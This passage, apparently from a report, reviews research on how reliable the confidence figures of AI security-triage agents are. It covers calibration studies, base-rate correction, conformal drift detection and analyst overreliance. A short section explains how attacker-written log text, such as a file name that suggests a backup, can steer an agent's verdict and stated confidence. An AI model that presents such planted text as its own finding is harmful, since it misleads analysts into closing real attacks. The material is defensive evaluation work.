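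Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped in some cases. An ordinary reviewer gave one short patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that later code would leave out the field the patch had added, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Overall, the instruction lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but it raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

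For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence almost equally on successes and failures, so the reviewer became more cautious but no better at finding errors. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates worked better, with an ECE of 0.01. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failures, as a SOC would want, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

Agreement between models was a poor sign of accuracy. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A SOC that compares two products on the same alert could therefore get the same wrong verdict from both, stated with confidence.

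### Multiplying confidence across steps

Some agents state their confidence after every step, so the vendor has to combine many figures into one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested three ways of asking for step confidence and several ways of combining the answers. The agents shopped in a simulated online store, did household tasks in a text simulator and used copies of real websites. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every test. When the last step's confidence was used as the score for the whole run, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the three ways of asking and five sets of tasks.

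Multiplying together the agent's confidence figures for each step seemed to work very well on the household tasks, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Matsnev checked this by replacing those figures with random numbers between 0 and 1, and then by using a score based only on the number of steps. The ranges cover the three ways of asking the agent for its confidence.

| Score for the run | Household tasks, AUROC | Shopping, AUROC | Websites, AUROC |
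|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's step confidences, multiplied | 0.90–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Random numbers, multiplied | 0.92–0.94 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 0.96–0.99 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.38–0.53 |

On the household tasks, random numbers predicted success about as well as the agent's confidence did. A product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step, and failed household runs were longer than successful ones. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so their product averages about 0.03 after five steps and one in a million after 20. (The formula in the paper takes a root that would remove most of this effect, but the published figures fit a plain product.)

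The same calculation could mislead a SOC, because AIDA searches more before a dismissal (4.79 times on average) than before an escalation (2.27). If AIDA had stated 95% confidence for each search, multiplying those figures would give about 78% for the average dismissal and 89% for the average escalation, even if both kinds of verdict were equally reliable. A buyer who sees a good AUROC for a combined score should ask for the AUROC of the number of steps alone.

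### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated investigation

Multiplying step confidences has another problem besides the length effect. Suppose each investigation has 20 steps, the agent states 98% confidence in each step, and 98% of steps turn out right, so its step confidence is perfectly calibrated. If a verdict is right only when all 20 steps are right, the share of right verdicts still depends on whether the errors are concentrated in a few investigations or spread across many.

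| How the errors fall | Calculation | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation contains more than one error | 1 − 20 × 0.02 | 60% |
| Errors are independent | 0.98²⁰ | 67% |
| All 20 steps fail together or none do | 0.98 | 98% |

For two steps, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right results at each step, and ρ is the correlation between the results at the two steps. Multiplying p₁ by p₂ gives only the first term. With both shares at 98%, both steps are right 96.04% of the time if they are uncorrelated and 98% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. This small gap grows over a long run.

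Errors often occur together because later steps build on earlier ones. If an agent reads a timestamp in the wrong time zone, every search that follows may cover the wrong hour. The probability that all the steps are right is the product of each step's probability of being right given that all the earlier ones were right. In the last row of the table, those probabilities are 98% for the first step and 100% for each of the others. An agent rarely has these figures, because it can't be sure that its earlier steps were right.

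Lin and colleagues looked for this dependence in real runs. In the household simulator, step results were positively correlated for both models tested, and multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated how reliable the runs were. On chains of questions, only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, and it barely did.

Positive correlation between steps makes the product of their confidences too low, so it can't explain why agents overestimate their success. If a vendor multiplies step confidences and the result is still much too high, the likely cause is that the step confidences are too high. Multiplication also assumes that one bad step ruins the verdict, which is wrong for an agent that notices a failed search and runs it again.

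### Checking confidence during the run

A tester can avoid multiplication by asking the agent, at several points in an investigation, how likely its final verdict is to be right. Lin and colleagues propose a score for such forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE):

1. The tester chooses checkpoints, such as every fifth search, by a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.
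2. At each checkpoint, the tester records the stated probability of a right final verdict.
3. When the outcome is known, the tester pairs every recorded probability with 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one.
4. The tester applies the ordinary ECE formula to all the pairs together.

Because the score pools all the checkpoints, errors at one can cancel errors at another. Suppose an agent always states 75% confidence and gets 82 of 100 investigations right. All 100 reach the first checkpoint, but only the 20 hardest reach the second, and eight of those end with the right verdict. That makes 120 pairs, of which 90 (75%) have a right verdict, so TC-ECE is zero. Yet at the second checkpoint the agent states 75% when only 40% of its verdicts will be right.

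The tester should therefore also report the error at each checkpoint and the number of investigations that reached it. Late checkpoints have few cases, which inflates ECE. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with groups of the same size. In their data, small group size explained most of the apparent difference between the worst checkpoint and the pooled score.

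Three experiments applied TC-ECE to four models, with runs of up to 50 steps. The pooled score hid some overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. If security agents follow the same pattern, analysts should be most sceptical of stated confidence near the end of long investigations, which are also likely to involve the hardest cases.

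### Do models act on their doubts?

An agent that can recognise a doubtful case also has to pass it on. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a framework called RiskEval. A model gains one point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and scores zero if it abstains. The instructions state the penalty. By the same reasoning as a SOC's cost rule for escalation, a model with confidence c should answer only if

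c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

At a penalty of 10, the model needs 91% confidence to answer, and at 100 it needs 99%.

The models almost never abstained, even at the heaviest penalties. On HLE, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of only 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, its choices matched the rule in 19% of cases. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct, because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right.

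The researchers then applied the rule outside the models, using each model's stated confidence. On HLE, this raised every model's average score in the heavy-penalty tests. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to nearly zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. The models were so overconfident that too many wrong answers still passed the threshold. A SOC should therefore let ordinary software decide which cases go to an analyst, as Google's sample playbook does, but only after recalibrating the confidence figures.

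### Confidence as commitment

A model's stated confidence may partly measure its commitment to an answer, as well as the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models first answered questions and gave a confidence figure for each answer, without any mention of abstaining. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

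For the four models that didn't use extended reasoning, confidence stated on a ten-label scale predicted the second decision better than it predicted correctness. The difference in AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 across all four models and both sets of questions. Token probabilities showed little or no such difference in most cases. They also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The four reasoning models showed the same tendency in their stated confidence.

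Part of this could occur even if a model's stated confidence is an honest estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict its decisions very well. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but hardly predicted correctness. The test isn't conclusive, because token probabilities may not capture all the evidence a model has about its answer. Further support comes from an experiment on Gemma 4, an open model, in which altering internal activity linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld answers.

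If this result extends to triage, a "95% confident" label on a dismissed alert may largely reflect how ready the agent is to stand by its verdict. An analyst who treats the label as additional evidence for the verdict would be counting the agent's commitment to it twice.

Kumaran's models withheld answers far more often than those in RiskEval, reaching 83% of cases for one combination of model and questions. This may be because Kumaran's models gave an answer first and then decided in a separate step whether to withhold it, whereas the RiskEval models decided whether to answer when they first saw the question. The models and questions also differed, so the cause is uncertain. A vendor could test whether a separate step makes a difference by adding one in which the agent either releases its verdict or passes the alert to an analyst.

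An agent may also commit to a conclusion that it would not reach again. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent using GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as irrelevant extra columns or a leading remark, and another 100 times with the data shuffled to destroy any real pattern.

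In six of the datasets, a single run might produce a "yes" that wasn't well supported. The agent's confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were. This task is closer to a security investigation than a quiz is, because the agent has to examine data and write up a conclusion. A SOC could try a similar check by shuffling which computer each log entry belongs to. If the agent still attributes a suspicious upload to a scheduled backup, its verdict probably didn't depend much on the logs.

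### When confidence can still rank cases

A confidence figure can be badly wrong as a probability and still help analysts choose which dismissals to recheck first. In Matsnev's shopping tests, GPT-5.1's final confidence, when asked for in the simplest way, had an ECE of 0.48 but an AUROC of 0.86. The number of steps alone had an AUROC of 0.74, so the confidence figure added useful information.

The same method did less well on other tasks. On household tasks, final confidence had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the number of steps. On website tasks, final confidence scored 0.42, so successful runs tended to have lower confidence than failed ones. Letting the agent see its earlier confidence figures and reasons raised the website result to 0.71 but lowered the shopping result to 0.81. A SOC therefore can't assume that a confidence ranking that works for phishing alerts will also work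 for suspicious logins.

Training can improve the ranking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state at each step how likely it was to complete its task. The training used a form of the Brier score to reward confidence that matched the eventual outcome. This table gives the AUROC on recorded runs that the model hadn't trained on.

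| Source of the prediction | Household tasks | Text adventure | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and length of output only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

After training, steps in the most confident tenth were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful run. But in two of the three environments, a predictor that ignored confidence did better. When Hathidara controlled for step number and output length, the trained confidence still had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, so it wasn't only a measure of length.

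In a further experiment, the model trained on household tasks as it carried them out. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no drop in its success rate. Most of the gain came from recognising at the start which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. In triage, recognising likely failures at the start would help a SOC send difficult alerts to analysts early. The model's weakness at judging attempts at the same task suggests that running an agent several times on one alert and keeping its most confident verdict would gain little.

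To train the model this way, a vendor needs access to its weights and many investigations with known outcomes. Such investigations are harder to get in a SOC than in a simulated shop.

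## Does confidence measured in a test hold on a live network?

A buyer can recalibrate an agent's confidence on labelled alerts, but the corrected figures apply only to similar alerts. On a live network, attacks are usually much rarer than in a test. Software, users and attacks also change over time, and attackers can choose some of what the agent sees. Of these differences, only the lower rate of attacks is simple to correct for.

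### Correcting for the base rate

Tests usually contain a much larger share of attacks than a working SOC sees, because a test with only three attacks can't measure a miss rate. Developers often balance training data too. *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) describes a network attack detector whose second stage learns from equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, with artificial examples added to the rarer class. Without a correction, a classifier trained this way produces scores suited to a network where half of all traffic is hostile.

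The correction uses odds, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability that the alert is harmless:

live odds = test odds × (live base odds / test base odds)

Suppose an agent's probabilities were perfectly calibrated in a test where half the alerts were attacks, and it now gives a live alert a 0.95 probability of being an attack. That probability is equivalent to odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the base odds in the test were 1. If one live alert in a thousand is an attack, the live base odds are 1/999, so the corrected odds are 19/999, a probability of about 0.019.

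Counting alerts gives the same answer. In the test, a score of 0.95 was 19 times as common among attacks as among harmless alerts, as it would be if 19% of attacks and 1% of harmless alerts received it. A million live alerts include 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless alerts. At those rates, 190 of the attacks and 9,990 of the harmless alerts would score 0.95, so attacks would make up 190 of the 10,180 alerts with that score, or 1.9%. If 18% of the test alerts were attacks, as in ALERT-BENCH, a calibrated score of 0.95 would correspond to an attack probability of about 0.08 on the same live network.

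The correction leaves the order of the alerts unchanged, so analysts can still start with the highest scores. But it changes which alerts are worth escalating. In a SOC where a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 9.1%, and an alert on this network needs a score of about 0.99 from the balanced test to reach it.

The formula assumes that both attacks and harmless alerts look the same on the live network as they did in the test. If a company's own maintenance scripts cause 2% of its harmless alerts to score 0.95, instead of the 1% seen in the test, the true probability is 0.9% and the corrected figure is twice what it should be. The attacks may differ too. Nearly all the attacks in ALERT-BENCH were web scans, so adjusting for how common attacks are would not show how far to trust the same agent on attacks that use stolen passwords.

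The SOC also has to estimate its base rate, but it can count only the attacks it has found. If it misses half of all attacks, its estimate will be half the true rate.

### Axelsson's argument

The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions in that time. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records come from an intruder.

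If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, that share falls to about 2%. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions at the lower false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor for intrusion detection.

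His calculation starts from raw log records, but a triage agent receives alerts that detection rules have already selected, so the base rate should be higher among alerts. The same arithmetic still applies.

When attacks are rare, dismissals also look reliable. Even with a poor detector, the absence of an alarm nearly always means there is no attack, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The table shows the effect for a SOC that receives a million alerts, 1,000 of them attacks. The second and third agents also escalate 1% of harmless alerts.

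| Agent | Attacks dismissed | Closed alerts that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 1,000 | 99.90% |
| Catches half of the attacks | 500 | 99.95% |
| Catches 90% of the attacks | 100 | 99.99% |

If one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, an agent that dismisses every alert misses every attack, yet its vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the alerts it closed were harmless. Rechecking a sample may not expose the problem, because an analyst who reviews 1,000 randomly chosen dismissals has a 37% chance of finding no attack. The buyer needs the miss rate, the share of real attacks that the agent dismisses, which these percentages don't measure.

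### How conformal methods reject unfamiliar inputs

*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a changed base rate, which it calls label shift, from two other changes. In covariate shift, some kinds of input become more or less common, as when a company moves to remote work and sign-ins from home multiply. In concept drift, the same evidence comes to mean something different, for example because attackers adopt a remote-support tool that only the IT department used before. It can be very hard to tell how much each change contributes to an agent's errors, so security researchers often call all three concept drift.

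An agent that has drifted out of date may stay confident. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed a separate check on each verdict of a malware classifier, called conformal evaluation. A simple version works like this:

1. The engineer sets aside labelled files that the classifier didn't train on.
2. For each one, software calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the file is for its class.
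3. When the classifier calls a new file harmless, the software calculates a p-value, the share of the set-aside harmless files that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. If the p-value is below a threshold for that class, the system withholds the verdict and sends the file for further analysis.

If only eight of 1,000 harmless files are at least as unusual as the new one, the p-value is 0.008. With a threshold of 0.05, the system would reject the verdict. It can do this before anyone knows whether the file is malicious.

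Conformal prediction uses the same p-values but guarantees an error rate only while new cases resemble old ones. Conformal evaluation treats a very low p-value as a sign that they no longer do. It therefore works as a warning system and guarantees nothing about the verdicts it accepts.

Barbero and colleagues tested faster versions, which they named Transcendent, on about 259,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a classifier on the first year and ran it on the next four without updating it. Within a year it did worse than random guessing, and its F1 averaged 0.48 over the four years. The best version of Transcendent takes a majority vote among ten copies of the classifier. On the apps whose verdicts it kept, F1 averaged 0.95. Keeping only verdicts that passed a threshold on the classifier's own probability raised F1 only to 0.53.

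Someone still has to deal with the rejected apps. Barbero and colleagues chose thresholds that initially rejected fewer than 15% of apps, or about 20 a day. The rate rose each year, and rejections averaged 26 a day over the test. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. Engineers can also use a rising rejection rate as a sign that the classifier needs retraining.

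These results are more realistic than those in the original Transcend paper. Jordaney and colleagues simulated drift by joining two separate collections of apps. Barbero and colleagues found that the malware in the two collections differed far more than it does under natural drift, which would have made the drifted apps easier to spot.

Conformal methods can also monitor a whole stream of cases. If the data hasn't shifted, suitably calculated p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a statistic, the conformal martingale, that grows when they aren't and stays small with high probability as long as the data doesn't shift. This limits false warnings but doesn't guarantee that the method will detect every shift.

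### What newer tests found

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) reports much weaker results. Cavallaro also worked on Transcend and Transcendent. The researchers compared 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and updated every classifier each month with 400 newly labelled apps.

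Depending on the score used, the 400 least certain verdicts in a month included only 17% to 31% of that month's errors, compared with about 12% for 400 chosen at random. Despite the updates, every classifier's F1 also fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month over the 30 months.

The researchers then let each system abstain on its least certain verdicts, with a threshold meant to produce 400 abstentions a month. The next table shows five of the 16 combinations.

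| Classifier and confidence score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, own probability | 0.385 | 0.311 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 0.384 | 0.454 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Random forest, own probability | 0.378 | 0.247 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| HCC, own probability | 0.391 | 0.258 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 0.391 | 0.432 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

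Abstaining lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the 16. F1 depends on how much malware the system correctly detects, so it can fall if the least certain verdicts include many correct detections. Those apps would go to an analyst, who might still identify them as malware, so a lower F1 doesn't necessarily mean more malware gets through.

Transcendent's four variants raised F1 on accepted apps by six to seven percentage points, more than any other method. But their ability to rank errors declined faster than that of the underlying classifiers. Their F1 was less than half the 0.95 that Barbero and colleagues reported. The two studies used different apps, updating schedules and ways of setting thresholds, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of these. Herzog and colleagues chose thresholds from past scores without labels, which is closer to what a SOC can do every month.

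The two HCC rows come from the same verdicts. The score that compares each app with similar training apps gave better results on the accepted apps, but by the end it ranked errors no better than chance. A buyer who tested it only in the first six months would have missed the decline.

A classifier's confidence can also become less useful for finding errors even as its accuracy improves. On an older collection of apps, with only 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 percentage points a month while the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.46, which is slightly worse than chance. F1 didn't fall on every dataset, so its steep fall in the main test isn't a general rate of decay.

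A classifier can also be wrong about inputs that look familiar. A method called CADE measures how far each app lies from the centre of its class, on the assumption that misclassified apps lie far from it. Among the 1% of apps it ranked as most typical, 16.8% of verdicts were wrong, about twice the rate for all apps in the test. Malware that closely resembles ordinary software would produce this pattern.

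The choice of nonconformity score matters for the same reason. Barbero and colleagues describe a score, for one common type of classifier, that treats a file as unusual if it lies close to the boundary between harmless and malicious. New malware that falls far from the boundary on the harmless side would look typical and pass the check.

Other changes can be more abrupt. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), a classifier's F1 fell to 0.72 on packed malware, which hides its code by compressing or encrypting it.

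### Drift on networks and in agents

Evidence from network traffic is more limited. In *FIRCE*, Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026) applied conformal evaluation to traffic from ten internet-connected consumer devices and retrained the detector when the method detected drift. F1 was above 0.999 on their own recordings. But the simplest version scored just as well without any retraining, so the new traffic was apparently not much harder to classify. Most of the attacks flooded a device with traffic, which is easier to recognise than an intruder using a valid password. Barrett and colleagues say they still need to test other attacks, including data theft and movement between computers.

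None of these studies tested a language-model agent. An engineer could apply conformal evaluation to one by calculating the nonconformity score from its stated confidence. But if the agent writes "0.95" beside most of its dismissals, those dismissals will all get the same p-value, and the method can't separate the familiar alerts among them from the strange ones. The method would need another measure, such as how closely the alert and the search results resemble past cases.

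An agent also depends on tools that can change while the model stays the same. If a software update renames the field that stores a user's address, the agent's usual search will return nothing, and the agent may dismiss an attack as confidently as it would have before the update. Lin and colleagues point out that a model cannot use introspection to estimate uncertainty that comes from outside it. Ordinary software can catch this fault by running a search that should always find something and warning the SOC if it finds nothing.

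### When an attacker chooses the case

Calibration is an average over many cases, so a well-calibrated agent can still be consistently wrong about a few kinds of case that an attacker can exploit. If an agent dismissed 1,000 test alerts with 99% confidence and was wrong about ten, it was perfectly calibrated on those alerts. But the ten errors may have something in common, such as a type of server whose logs the agent misreads. An attacker who discovers this could target only those servers, and the agent could then be wrong about every alert the attacker causes while still stating 99% confidence.

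Twenty extra errors among 100,000 dismissals would lower the SOC's overall share of correct verdicts by only 0.02 percentage points. An attacker who can try variations against a copy of the same product may also find such cases without knowing how the agent works.

The base-rate correction assumes that live attacks look like the ones in the test, so it doesn't help when an attacker imitates harmless activity. Barbero and colleagues consider conformal prediction unsuitable for adversarial settings because new cases there don't resemble old ones in the way its guarantee requires. Conformal evaluation can detect some of those differences, but not if the attacker makes malicious activity look typical.

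The drift studies don't measure this risk. Malware authors try to evade detectors in general, so their apps contain some adversarial change, but nobody in these tests tried to defeat the rejection method itself. Herzog and colleagues say their study covers only natural drift, and Barrett and colleagues leave robustness against an adversary as an open problem.

### Text that outsiders can write

Language-model agents are also vulnerable because outsiders write some of the text they read as evidence. Email subjects, file names and requested web addresses can end up in a log. The model receives them in the same stream of text as its instructions, and nothing in how it generates words strictly separates the two. Developers can train a model to treat log text only as data, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

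The model calculates its verdict, reasons and stated confidence from all the text that precedes them, so a misleading passage can affect all three. The agent may then present an outsider's claim as its own finding. The medical models made a similar mistake when they repeated a colleague's wrong answer as confirmation of their own reasoning. Agreement between runs offers little protection, because every run reads the same passage. A second model that reviews the verdict may also read that passage.

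An attacker can choose a file name that suggests a backup, so the name alone is weak evidence. A record of the scheduled job is better evidence if it comes from a system the attacker couldn't have altered. The investigation record could therefore mark evidence that an outsider might have written, and the SOC could avoid automatically closing any alert whose dismissal depends on that evidence alone.

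### What worst-case calibration can guarantee

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that small, deliberate changes to inputs can significantly harm a neural classifier's calibration. They propose replacing average calibration with certified calibration, which bounds how bad a calibration measure could become if an attacker altered every input within a set limit.

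A simplified example with invented numbers shows the idea. A classifier gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, and 90 are right. Its Brier score is 0.09. Suppose an existing certification method proves that no permitted change can alter any verdict or move the confidence outside the range from 80% to 97%. The worst case is then 80% confidence in every right verdict and 97% in every wrong one:

worst Brier score = 0.9 × (0.80 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.97 − 0)² = 0.130

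No attacker who stays within the limit can push the score on these cases above 0.130. Emde and colleagues derive exact formulas that bound the Brier score. Expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound, because a change in confidence can move a verdict from one group to another, and errors within a group can cancel out. They approximate its worst case by solving an optimisation problem. They also attack a model's calibration deliberately during training, which can improve it.

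The guarantee depends on the limit set on changes to the input. For an image, an engineer can cap how much each pixel changes. A log entry has no obvious equivalent, since one changed word can reverse its meaning, and an attacker may use a different technique instead of slightly altering a known one. If the limit allows unlimited changes, the worst possible Brier score is 1, and the guarantee is useless to the buyer. The guarantee also applies to a set of test cases and doesn't identify which live verdict is wrong.

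Certification can also be expensive. A common method, randomised smoothing, runs a model on many noisy copies of each input, often thousands. That may be affordable for a small classifier, but at AIDA's cost of about 11 cents per alert, 1,000 runs on one alert would cost about $110. Engineers would also need a sensible way to add noise to an investigation.

A SOC can get a more modest guarantee by rechecking a random sample of dismissals, whatever confidence the agent stated. If analysts recheck 2% of dismissals and the agent dismisses 20 alerts from an attack, the analysts have a 33% chance of seeing at least one of those alerts. The attacker can't reduce that chance by making the agent more confident, though the analysts still have to recognise the attack.

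## Do explanations and confidence scores help analysts decide?

An analyst can make the wrong decision even when the explanation is faithful and the confidence score is calibrated. Suppose an agent closes an alert about a large upload because the file name contains "backup", and it reports that reason with a calibrated confidence of 90%. A careful analyst would notice that an attacker could have chosen the file name, but one with 300 alerts left to review might see "backup" and "90%" and move on, even though one in ten alerts dismissed this way is an attack. Researchers have to record what analysts decide with and without the explanation to find out whether it helps.

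### Relying on an agent too much or too little

Overreliance means accepting an agent's verdict when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, so whether it helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

For example, an agent might dismiss 1,000 alerts, 20 of which are attacks. An analyst who accepts every dismissal is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 attacks. A second analyst reads the explanations and reopens ten of the attacks and 30 harmless alerts. Her accuracy is lower, at 96%, because she makes 40 mistakes instead of 20, so the explanations would look like a failure in a study that reports only accuracy. But if a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, she has cut total harm from 200 units to 130.

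Written reasons can cause overreliance if the analyst checks whether the text is convincing instead of checking the logs. Singh and Mulgund found in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* that professionals' attention moved from the alert to the explanation, so explanations redistributed mental work without removing it. The need to defend a decision also affected when people overrode the system. An analyst who expects a manager to question her may find it safer to agree with a verdict that comes with written reasons.

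### What security staff say they want

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine-learning tools and showed them four kinds of explanation. Most participants expected each kind to help, although few had used any of them.

| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had already encountered it |
|---|---|---|
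| The features that mattered most | 15 | 3 |
| A confidence score | 14 | 7 |
| Similar past cases | 16 | 3 |
| Relevant history of the file or address | 16 | 4 |

Ten participants wanted explanations for checking whether the model was right, and nine for understanding the attack. Nobody mentioned confidence scores for understanding the attack, since a score contains no information about what happened. One participant suggested investigating by hand anything below 70% certainty. For dismissals, that policy would be too lax in many SOCs. An alert dismissed with a calibrated confidence of 71% has a 29% chance of being an attack, well above the 9.1% threshold in the earlier cost example.

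Some participants worried that explanations would create more work or overload analysts. Another feared that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to treat a real attack as a false alarm. The interviews predate today's language-model agents, whose fluent explanations could make that mistake more likely.

For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. First-line analysts wanted a short summary, the main evidence and the next step. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." Participants rarely mentioned using detailed feature graphs or uncertainty figures during live work. Incident responders wanted to know how several alerts were related, and senior staff wanted more technical detail.

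Participants were also willing to accept less accurate predictions if the explanations seemed relevant and well supported. That could help a vendor sell its product, but it is a concern for a SOC, because analysts may tolerate poor accuracy when the explanations are plausible.

Rastogi and colleagues converted statements from the interviews into trust scores and drew a curve, which rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls when there is too much. The curve summarises opinions and doesn't show how much detail leads to the best decisions. They also report a pilot in which explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert, but they don't give the number of participants or the share of correct decisions. In the same pilot, analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. If the model was overconfident, a closer match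 would mean more overreliance.

Trust ratings are also hard to interpret in other studies, because a high rating is desirable only if the AI deserves it. *ContextBuddy* (2025), for example, asked people who had classified intrusion alerts to rate statements about whether the AI was dependable and whether they were wary of it.

### An experiment with four displays

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured decisions as well as opinions. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of these displays:

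- a confidence bar;
- written reasons, limited to two or three sentences;
- a counterfactual, which described a change that would alter the recommendation, such as removing the sender's address from a list of known threats;
- a combined display, with a confidence bar and a button that revealed written reasons.

Participants classified each alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers. The recommendations came from a fixed template based on GPT, so participants weren't reviewing a full investigation by an agent.

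| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Participants did significantly better with the combined display than with confidence or written reasons alone. The combined display's advantage over the counterfactual could be due to chance. Each accuracy figure covers 96 decisions (24 people with four alerts each), so the 17-point gap between the best and worst displays is about 16 decisions.

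These results show that the form of an explanation can affect decisions, but they don't show that explanations are better than none, because every participant saw some kind of explanation with every alert. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the recommendations were right. If 90% were right, participants using any of the displays would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. The accuracy figures also don't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

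Rajhans calls the 23% of changed decisions "justified", but the measure counted every change after reading, including changes from right to wrong. Less experienced participants sometimes accepted written reasons without questioning them, which may explain why those reasons were the fastest to use. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary because the sample was small.

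### What experiments in other fields found

Much more evidence comes from outside security. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks included diagnosing disease, classifying images and detecting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

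People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap in performance in standard deviations), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of answers (g = −0.27), as analysts do in triage.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same screens and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

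| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI. If so, the same explanation could help a senior analyst and mislead a trainee.

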